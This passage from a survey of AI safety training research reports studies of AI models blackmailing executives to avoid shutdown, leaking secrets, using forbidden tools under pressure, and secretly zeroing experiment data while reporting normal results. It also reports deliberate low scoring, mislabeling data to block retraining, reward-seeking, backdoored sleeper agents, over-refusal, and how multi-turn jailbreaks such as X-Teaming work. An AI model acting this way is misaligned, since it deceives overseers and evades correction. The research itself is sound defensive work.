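3. Each reply gets a score, which counts the correct answers in the reply itself and in everything that follows from it.
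4. Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message.

The score in the third step is

*s*(reply) = *correct*(reply) + Σ *s*(next replies)

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply that only says "I disagree" earns nothing by itself, but it scores 3 if it leads to three correct answers later.

These trees contained more examples of resisting than of accepting, so the researchers discarded some of the resisting examples to balance the two. For comparison, they trained one version only on resisting examples and another only on accepting examples. The table shows averages over three training runs for Llama 3.1 70B.

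| Measure | No extra training | Accept-only | Resist-only | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts misinformation | 60.8% | 85.8% | 15.1% | 22.7% |
| Correct before "Are you sure?" | 73.1% | 65.2% | 43.9% | 73.2% |
| Correct after "Are you sure?" | 40.1% | 55.7% | 43.5% | 73.4% |
| Keeps a correct answer when challenged | 54.5% | 41.7% | 50.7% | 80.4% |
| Replaces a wrong answer when corrected | 61.5% | 66.2% | 13.7% | 68.7% |

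Resist-only training gave the best results on misinformation, but the resulting model accepted only 13.7% of valid corrections, and some training runs ended with a model that refused to answer questions at all.

Two of the test conversations show the difference between the resist-only model and the balanced model. In the first, the model had correctly said that Rolls-Royce bought Bentley in 1931, and its partner insisted on 1998. Both models kept the right answer. In the second, the model had wrongly said that Geoff Hurst was England's only scorer in the 1966 World Cup final, and its partner pointed out that Martin Peters had scored in the 78th minute. The balanced model accepted the correction. The resist-only model said it was unconvinced and invented an own goal by a German player to explain away Peters's goal. It had learned to disagree, which worked in the first conversation because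 the partner was wrong.

Like the Bentley conversation, a safety test with only manipulative users would fail to detect a model that rejects good arguments along with bad ones. This failure is the conversational version of over-refusal, and detecting it requires test users whose arguments should persuade the model.

Balanced training also seems to carry over to a new tactic. The misinformation test used logical arguments, which the model had seen in training, though on other questions. "Are you sure?" is closer to a held-out tactic because it is insistence without an argument, and balanced training eliminated the 33-point loss it had caused. To find out why, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied the 8B model's decisions to switch or stay. They could predict about 96% of them from the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the other speaker sounded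 made no significant difference. A model that decides by comparing answers this way doesn't have to recognize the tactic.

This helps less with harmful requests. A model can compare 1931 and 1998 with what it knows about Bentley, but it has no such way to check whether a user is really a nurse.

### From single messages to long conversations

By 2024, several defences stopped nearly all automated attacks that used a single message. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) tested four of these defences, all on versions of Llama 3 8B, by having experienced red teamers attack them through an ordinary chat window. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 harmful requests, each spending at most 30 minutes on it. An attack counted as a success only if a human reviewer, and then GPT-4o, judged that it had worked.

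Against the three open defences, the red teamers succeeded on 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more requests than six automated attacks combined. One of the three was latent adversarial training, so even training against attacks that adapted throughout had left a large gap. The fourth defence, a closed model called CYGNET, had resisted every automated attack in its developers' tests, but the red teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, taking an average of 16.5 minutes per success. They also did better against CYGNET than against a related defence that had looked weaker in automated tests, so those tests had ranked the two in the wrong order.

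The study changed two things at once by using new attackers who were human and could send several messages. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one message, but nobody tested the same people with only one. The people also had a time limit, while the programs had a computing limit. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a direct comparison.

An automated attack shows the effect of conversation length more clearly. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the conversational attack of the same name, which was used in the self-play tests. One model plans the conversation by choosing a persona, a setting and a route from a harmless topic to the harmful one. For example, it might choose a museum curator preparing an exhibit on chemical warfare. A second model writes the messages, and a third scores every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance).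 If the score falls, a fourth component rewrites the last message and tries again.

Rahman and colleagues varied the maximum conversation length in attacks on one defended Llama model, with ten plans per request and the rewriting switched off. The attack succeeded on 19.5% of requests with a limit of two turns, 92.7% with eight and 87.8% with ten. Longer conversations also give the attacker more chances, so gradual build-up doesn't explain the whole increase. Still, a developer who tested only very short conversations would have badly overestimated this model's safety.

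The gap also appeared in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GCG and PAIR each succeeded on 3% of requests against it, while X-Teaming succeeded on 67.9% with up to 50 plans per request. Self-play on single messages did reduce X-Teaming's success, so single-message training gives some protection in long conversations, but single-message scores greatly overstate how much.

### Training on saved conversations

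The obvious remedy is to train on long conversations. Rahman and colleagues ran X-Teaming on 10,000 harmful requests and saved 30,000 conversations averaging about five turns. Where an attack had worked, they replaced the harmful answers with refusals. The dataset, XGuard-Train, is static training data, although the attacker adapted to a model's answers while generating the conversations.

They fine-tuned two models on 14,000 of these conversations mixed with ordinary examples. One control used only the ordinary examples, and another used those plus SafeMTData, an older and much smaller set of multi-turn attacks. SafeMTData comes from the developers of ActorAttack, which approaches a harmful topic through people and things connected with it. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. They ran both multi-turn attacks against the finished models, and the last column covers disguised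 requests in a single message.

| Model | Safety data added | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Single messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 80.5% | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 79.2% | 21.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 28.8% |

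Each dataset worked best against the attack it came from, which is ActorAttack for SafeMTData and X-Teaming for XGuard-Train. Both datasets also gave Llama substantial protection against the other dataset's attack, but they gave Qwen very little.

The Llama figures also depend on the attacker's budget. Rahman and colleagues report that X-Teaming with a larger budget succeeded 93.7% of the time against the model trained on SafeMTData and 52.2% of the time against the model trained on XGuard-Train. The second model still failed on about half the requests, even though X-Teaming had produced its training data.

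In a separate test on Llama 3 8B, training on SafeMTData reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 79.0% to 21.4%. It also reduced the success rate of Crescendo, which moves towards a harmful topic step by step, from 60% to 12%. But X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8% of requests, compared with 85.5% for the original model. This suggests that ActorAttack is more similar to Crescendo, which also escalates in a fairly fixed pattern, than to X-Teaming, which tries many different plans and revises its messages.

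Variety may explain why XGuard-Train did better overall. X-Teaming's plans scored 0.70 on a measure of variety, compared with 0.28 for ActorAttack's. But XGuard-Train also supplied roughly nine times as many conversations, and no control used datasets of equal size.

Training on long conversations made almost no difference to how the model handled disguised requests in single messages (last column), so a developer needs both kinds of data.

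Researchers have continued to build defences from saved conversations. *TRACE* (2026), which tests models with multi-turn attacks, uses XGuard-Train to build one of its defended targets. Another defence, Red-Queen-Guard, is trained with direct preference optimization on 11,200 saved examples, with safe answers written by a much larger Llama model. Neither method runs an attacker against the model during training.

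### Training methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for better training methods. The work, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, covered ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small open model and seeing the scores. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

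They tried to close the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents maximized the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each one. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall, however well it did on the others.

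The best methods closed 67% of the gap for jailbreaks and 82% for deception, but only 26% for sycophancy. On held-out benchmarks, the top method outperformed the original model for all ten failures. The held-out benchmark for jailbreaks used an unfamiliar attack family, and the one for sycophancy included user pushback over several turns. Chen and colleagues then ran Petri, a tool in which another model generates a scenario and applies pressure for one, three or five turns. The selected methods did better than no training for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

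However, benchmark gains didn't always carry over to conversations. In one variant, the agents could try only methods that a judge considered surprising. Their best sycophancy method beat the best one found without that restriction on the benchmarks, but it did worse under Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

These methods mostly used static data. Of the 1,601 proposals, 94% used templates or other programmatic data, 88% used public datasets and 74% used the model's own answers. 41% also added hostile material such as jailbreak suffixes or false premises, but this is closer to a fixed set of attacks than to an attacker that learns. Reinforcement learning was rare, partly because of the time limit.

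The method that performed best on deception shows what good static data can look like. It extends the consistency training described earlier by planting a statement in a prompt and asking the model to continue truthfully. The model learns to correct a false statement, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital, and to carry on when an otherwise identical prompt contains the true one. Because the prompts differ only in whether the statement is true, a model that always contradicted them would fail half the time. Persuasion-balanced training guards against stubbornness in the same way.

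The agents adapted as researchers, revising their methods after each round of scores, rather than as attackers. Chen and colleagues extended this approach to an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours choosing training data for it, using Petri's adversarial conversations as the test. The best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples, built from templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Adversarial testing therefore guided the choice of a static dataset, but the study used Petri both to select that dataset and to produce the final score, so this isn't a held-out result.

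Chen and colleagues also tested whether resistance to one kind of attack carries over to others. They gave each of three teams of agents a single jailbreak benchmark to optimize for. The typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. On the tests that a team hadn't optimized for, the average change was close to zero for all three winning methods. A similar run on prompt injection closed 71% of the gap on its own benchmark and 2% on a second, but made the model worse on a third (−12%). The broader methods had generalized because the agents had to satisfy several different tests together.

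Optimizing for one benchmark also rewarded blanket refusal. On HarmBench, methods that failed a separate over-refusal check closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for those that passed. In the worst case across the benchmarks, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

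## Agents under situational pressure

Models that refuse harmful requests in chat often take harmful actions as agents when their circumstances reward it. When Anthropic trained a model on situations close to those in the tests, its test scores improved but its behaviour elsewhere did not. Both improved with training on a fixed dataset that was quite different from the tests and included explanations of why some decisions were better than others. We know much less about training against pressure that adapts to the agent, because the main experiments used scenarios written in advance.

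### Blackmail in a fictional company

In the agentic misalignment tests that Anthropic published in 2025, a model plays Alex, an agent that reads and sends a company's email. In the best-known scenario, nobody asks Alex to do anything harmful, but it learns from the inbox that an executive named Kyle will shut it down at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. The researchers ruled out honest ways to prevent the shutdown by specifying that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.

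The researchers tested 16 models and varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a goal conflict. In one goal conflict, for example, Alex had instructions to serve American interests while the company was turning towards a global approach. In a second scenario, Alex could leak a defence contractor's blueprints to a rival that shared Alex's goal. The table shows how often six of the models took the harmful action, out of 100 runs each.

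| Model | Blackmail, both motives | Blackmail, replacement only | Leak, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |

When neither motive was present, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of one model ended in a leak. So the pressure mattered, not just access to secrets. But a model's response to one kind of pressure poorly predicted its response to another. GPT-4.1 never blackmailed Kyle when the only pressure was the threat of replacement, yet it leaked the blueprints almost every time under a goal conflict.

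Adding instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage or disclose confidential information helped only partly. With both motives present, Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%, and its leak rate fell from 96% to 75%.

These rates don't measure how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, because the researchers kept revising the prompts to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4 misbehave. At the time, they knew of no such case in real use. The revision was in effect a manual search for prompts that worked on those two models, but the prompts also worked on most of the others.

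### Pressure in twelve steps

PropensityBench, whose scenarios give the agent a permitted tool that always fails and a forbidden one that works, raises the pressure gradually. The agent first gets up to 12 turns with no pressure. It then receives up to 12 messages of increasing urgency, with up to 12 more turns after each. Under time pressure, for example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The agent's instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the damage it would do. Sehwag and colleagues count a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool even once.

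| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Some of the increase under pressure may come from having more chances to fail, since a full run can last 156 turns instead of 12. But the messages probably caused much of the increase, since more than 90% of GPT-4o's misuse came immediately after one of them.

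I think the last column is more worrying for anyone who hopes refusal training teaches a model about consequences.

For that column, the researchers gave the forbidden tool a milder name, such as "enable_direct_log_access_mode" instead of "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access". The tool's function and the warnings stayed the same. The failure rate of o4-mini nearly quadrupled, which suggests that it had relied heavily on a surface cue, the tool's name. Ignorance of the rule can't explain the increase, because when Sehwag and colleagues asked directly, the models answered more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the tool.

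Misuse was most common in cybersecurity scenarios and in those about self-proliferation, where an agent copies itself or gathers resources. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that safety training may not have covered self-proliferation. Cybersecurity is a much more familiar topic, so missing coverage explains at most part of the pattern.

### Refusals that stop at the text

Most refusal training teaches a model what to write. An agent also decides which tools to call, and learning to refuse in chat may not affect those decisions.

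Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six frontier models with jailbreaks in fields such as medicine and finance, giving them mock tools that returned sensitive data. They looked for runs in which the model refused the request in its final message but had already made a forbidden tool call. This happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, even with a system prompt telling the model to check that each action was authorized. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79% of the runs where it refused in words, compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these models may have declined because they noticed the problem after seeing the data, but by then a real tool would already have carried out the call.

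Claude also looked much safer overall. Under a neutral prompt, it made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of this to Claude using no tools in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one tool call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This reading seems slightly harsh, since using no tools is a good way to refuse a harmful request.

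*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It tests five open models on matching versions of 384 harmful requests, one in plain chat, one with tools, and one with tools and jailbreak-style pressure. For requests that the model refused in chat, the table shows how often the matching versions with tools led to an unsafe tool call.

| Model | With tools | With tools and added pressure |
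|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 9.8% | 9.8% |

For three of the five models, the added pressure made no difference or slightly lowered the rate. Moving from chat to tools was enough to undo many refusals. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so this change in wording may account for part of the effect.

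Gupta and colleagues also measured the models' internal refusal signal, which was weaker with tools than in chat for four of the five models. Restoring the signal to its chat level prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. Strengthening a refusal learned in chat is therefore an imprecise remedy for an agent that still needs to use tools.

However, refusal training on chat examples can sometimes carry over to tool use. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuned seven small open models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers, none involving tools. They then measured how often the models fetched a web page to help with new harmful tasks. This rate fell by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 55 for Hermes 3 and 62 for Mistral Nemo. These three still fetched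 pages for at least 94.9% of harmless tasks. The other four either stopped using tools for some or all harmless tasks or began repeating tool-call tokens. This evidence is early, with only one training run per model, but it shows that static refusal training can transfer from text to actions, though not reliably.

### The gap in Claude 4's training

Anthropic attributes the blackmail described earlier to Claude 4's harmlessness training, which consisted almost entirely of chat. Kutasov and colleagues also considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether it was a side effect of training for other abilities. They came to favour the shortage of safety training outside chat as the explanation because better safety data reduced the misbehaviour and further reinforcement learning reduced it more. In a shorter account, they report that a smaller model's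 misalignment rate fell only slightly before levelling off during a scaled-down version of the usual post-training.

Some researchers think a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of fiction about AIs that turn against people. A scenario with a threatened AI and a compromised executive reads like the start of such a story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

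As a simple partial remedy, Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to harmful chat requests used in reinforcement learning. The user's message stayed the same, and the tools were useless for answering it. Mixing these examples into training made scores on the honeypot tests improve slightly faster, even though the examples contained no agentic tasks or new attacks.

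### Practising the test or learning the reasons

Kutasov and colleagues' main experiments, which started from Sonnet 4, used three honeypot tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The first remedy was to train the model on transcripts of good behaviour in similar scenarios, which helped only a little. In many of those transcripts, the model did its task without discussing the temptation.

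For the second version, they generated the answers with an added instruction telling the model to think about its role, act openly and respect established rules. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned to give such answers without it. The answers explained why the agent should not, for instance, falsify a record to avoid being replaced. This version worked much better. They repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the improvement was not due to the amount of data.

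In the third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defences that can act without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, because people who know the grid should make that decision. It then suggests letting small, reversible actions run automatically while keeping human approval for serious ones.

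| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, good behaviour only | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar honeypots, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, but in separate automated audits that covered a much wider range of misbehaviour, honeypot training did not help, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score of those compared. Adding reasons to the answers was evidently not enough when the training situations were so close to the test.

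Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the honeypot scenarios, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in the original test. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison supports the experiment's result but does not confirm it.

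Training on situations unlike the test taught the model very little when the answers were mediocre. The advice dataset depended on a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely better than no training and far worse than honeypots with reasons. Without a separate step that improved the users' questions, the rate was still only 2%.

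The honeypot and advice datasets therefore differ both in their situations and in how carefully Claude prepared the answers. To separate these effects, researchers would have to put the honeypot answers through the same rewriting and repeat the audits. The experiment does show that a model trained on a fixed set of realistic, high-pressure scenarios can overfit to them, much as it can to a fixed list of harmful prompts, and that training on conversations that put no pressure on the model can transfer to high-pressure situations.

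### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also tried changing the model's predictions about how AIs in general behave. They trained a base model on generated documents about Claude's constitution, written to resemble blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and then gave it brief ordinary chat training. They added fictional stories in which AIs behave well. With a large set of both documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than in the Sonnet 4 experiments because this was a different model, tested on blackmail alone.

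Many of the stories described ordinary but difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They included the character's thoughts so that the model could learn reasons as well as actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the documents cut misbehaviour on the honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aimed for characters with good psychological health, such as ones who set boundaries and stay calm under criticism, but they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

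This training also improved results beyond the honeypots. Models trained on the documents and then on high-quality chats did better on a light version of the automated audits, and they kept their lead through later reinforcement learning, which could have erased it.

Training on the documents took far more data than training on the advice, and blackmail was still declining as the document collection grew towards 350 million tokens. But the methods' effects were additive, so a developer can combine them.

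### Searching for new failures

All of these datasets are static. Kutasov and colleagues didn't generate new honeypots against the trained model, retrain it on the ones that worked and search again. PropensityBench doesn't adapt to the agent either, because Sehwag and colleagues wrote its messages before the run.

A fair test of adaptive training would need a generator that learns which situations make the current agent misbehave. The generator would also need an incentive to vary those situations, or it might keep producing versions of the blackmail story, much as KataGo's attackers kept producing cyclic attacks. The control agent would train on the same number of fixed scenarios with equally well-reasoned answers, since the quality of the answers made a large difference. Both agents would then face a kind of situation that neither had seen, along with ordinary tasks to check that they still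 finish their work.

Adversarial training requires finding scenarios in which models fail, and researchers have already done this for testing. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote simulated deployments, ran them with the auditing tool Petri, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios to find failures. They then ran each finished scenario 20 times per model.

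In one scenario, the agent works at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Its manager has overruled it and restricted its posting rights. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone normally. It admitted the change only when the manager asked it directly. In a second scenario, the founder of a failing start-up asks the agent to tidy up files that show a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, the agent learns that its company has published a misleading safety result and that leadership won't correct it.

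| Model | Secretly changed the experiment | Openly changed it without permission | Tampered with financial records | Leaked confidential information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0 | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 11 of 20 | 0 | 1 of 20 |
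| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 |

The counts are not a fair basis for ranking the models, because Lynch and colleagues developed each scenario against only a few of them, and a different search might have found weaknesses in the rest. In the fraud case, a user asks for something harmful, so the case tests refusal inside an agent's work more than situational pressure.

Even so, the search found problems that the original blackmail evaluation no longer detects. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that evaluation, yet several of them overrode their operators in the search. The perfect scores may also slightly overstate how well the models behave, since Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of evaluation awareness.

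Many of the new failures also have a different motive. The agent in the blackmail test protects itself or its assigned goal, whereas the agents that interfered with the experiment were acting on an ethical objection. Lynch and colleagues studied this more closely by asking models to label transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the models were told that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, it gave the wrong label in only 3.3% of calls. GPT-5.5 mislabeled 11.1% under the original prompt, though the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about.

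With a clearer definition of compliance, Opus 4.8 answered correctly 92.2% of the time. The share of wrong labels fell to between 6.7% and 23.3% for the other Claude models tested, though several of them often declined to give a label.

This complicates the case for teaching reasons, because a model that has learned to act on ethical reasons may also act on them when it should object openly and stop. Anthropic has used Kutasov and colleagues' methods to train every model released since Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without those methods, so their experiments can't show whether the training caused the mislabelling. Claude's constitution favours open objection over covert action, so the training data would need to include cases in which the agent is right about the harm but has no authority to intervene.

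## Models that learn to recognize a test

Training a model on tempting scenarios can improve its test scores without improving its conduct anywhere else. A model that stops resorting to blackmail in these tests may have learned that blackmail is wrong, or it may have learned that finding a shutdown notice and a compromising secret in the same inbox probably means it is being tested.

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. If *a* is the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, then

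measured misbehaviour = *a* · *m*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *m*₀

where *m*₁ is the misbehaviour rate when the model recognizes the test and *m*₀ is the rate when it doesn't. Suppose *m*₁ is 5% and *m*₀ is 30%. If training raises *a* from 10% to 60%, the measured rate falls from 27.5% to 15%, although neither *m*₁ nor *m*₀ has changed. In real use, where nothing looks like a test, the model would still misbehave 30% of the time.

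Held-out tests only partly solve this problem. They can expose a model that has memorized particular disguises, but a model that recognizes tests in general could pass honeypots it has never seen.

### A hidden behaviour that survived adversarial training

The best-known early demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to act normally until a trigger, often an innocuous one, appeared in the prompt, and then to pursue a harmful aim. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that this hidden behaviour could survive the standard remedies of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they looked safe in testing but kept the harmful behaviour.

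Suppose a model misbehaves when it sees its trigger and, less reliably, when it sees similar text. Attackers who don't know the trigger will mostly find the similar text. Training on those examples penalizes misbehaviour there, and the model can avoid the penalty by responding only to the exact trigger. Later searches then find nothing. In min-max terms, the inner search missed the worst-case input, and the outer step made that input harder to find.

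Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, so their experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces something similar. But a model could also learn, without anyone planting the trigger, to behave this way when an input doesn't look like a test.

### Awareness in OpenAI's o3

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published a study of training against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals the developers didn't intend. The training was a form of deliberative alignment, the method of reasoning from written rules described earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that the training reduced covert behaviour, but that some of it also at least doubled the rate of evaluation awareness. He adds that awareness rose even though the training run was very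 small and the researchers had discarded every training example that mentioned evaluation.

To estimate how much awareness contributed to the good behaviour, the researchers edited the model's reasoning in two directions:

- They took transcripts in which the model reasoned about being in an evaluation and removed that reasoning. Covert behaviour increased.
- They took transcripts without such reasoning and inserted some from other transcripts. Covert behaviour decreased.

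So awareness accounts for only part of the good behaviour, and Hobbhahn offers two possible reasons. The model may weigh several considerations at once, or it may still be aware of the test after the researchers delete the visible signs. If the second is true, this kind of experiment could underestimate the effect of awareness.

Evaluation awareness can also grow without honeypot training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) studied a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. Over that stretch, the share of answers in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests.

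They also tracked a broader habit they call metagaming, in which the model reasons about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. The table compares the late capabilities checkpoint with the version of o3 that OpenAI released after alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | |
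| Scoring low on purpose to avoid restrictions | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The log test's result is the most impressive and the hardest to interpret. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons or to stop mentioning the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

Metagaming and misbehaviour rose together in the second row, which doesn't fit the idea that a model behaves well whenever it notices a test. The model seemed to make the misaligned choices partly to avoid limits on its deployment or abilities. A model can also misjudge what a test rewards. It might recognize an alignment test but conclude that the right answer is to follow every instruction, including the dangerous ones.

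Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed such reasoning in only about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. In tests, the rate was often above 20%, so test conditions are quite unlike the conditions in which people use the model.

### Doing what the grader wants

Recognizing a test matters most if the model aims to pass it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, meaning whatever process scores its outputs. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model with the goals its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

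They separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Neither set described how AI models behave, only what the grader rewards and what leadership prefers, so the copies couldn't just imitate a described model.

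Putting these claims in documents instead of the prompt was important because a capable model may treat a preference stated in the prompt as a trap, as GPT-5.5 did in one example.

Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. The table shows how often they broke it. The checkpoints came from o3's capabilities training and had received no safety training.

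| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion. Its honesty in the other condition therefore seems to have depended on expecting honesty to score well, even though the same documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

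Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, its choices changed comparatively little. For models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please one authority, the method correctly identified that authority.

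Some evidence points against a general trend. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blogger writing as vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, but the o3 result also comes from a single training run, so we don't know how common the pattern is.

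Honeypot training may teach a reward-seeking model only what graders want in honeypots. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from the anti-scheming study, in which the benefits of alignment training carried over clearly less well when the model had paid more attention to how it was graded.

In adversarial training, an attacker searches for inputs on which the judge marks the model down. If a reward-seeking model predicts the judge correctly, the attacker finds no such inputs, and training can finish with the reward-seeking still in place. Static training on the same scenarios can miss reward-seeking too, but people are less likely to take it as proof that a determined search found no failures.

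A more advanced version of the problem would be a model that behaves well in training to keep its goals from changing. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about whether its actions will be reinforced. In the paper's examples, the goals it was protecting appeared to match what its developers wanted, but a model could use the same reasoning to protect worse goals.

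### How unrewarded habits spread

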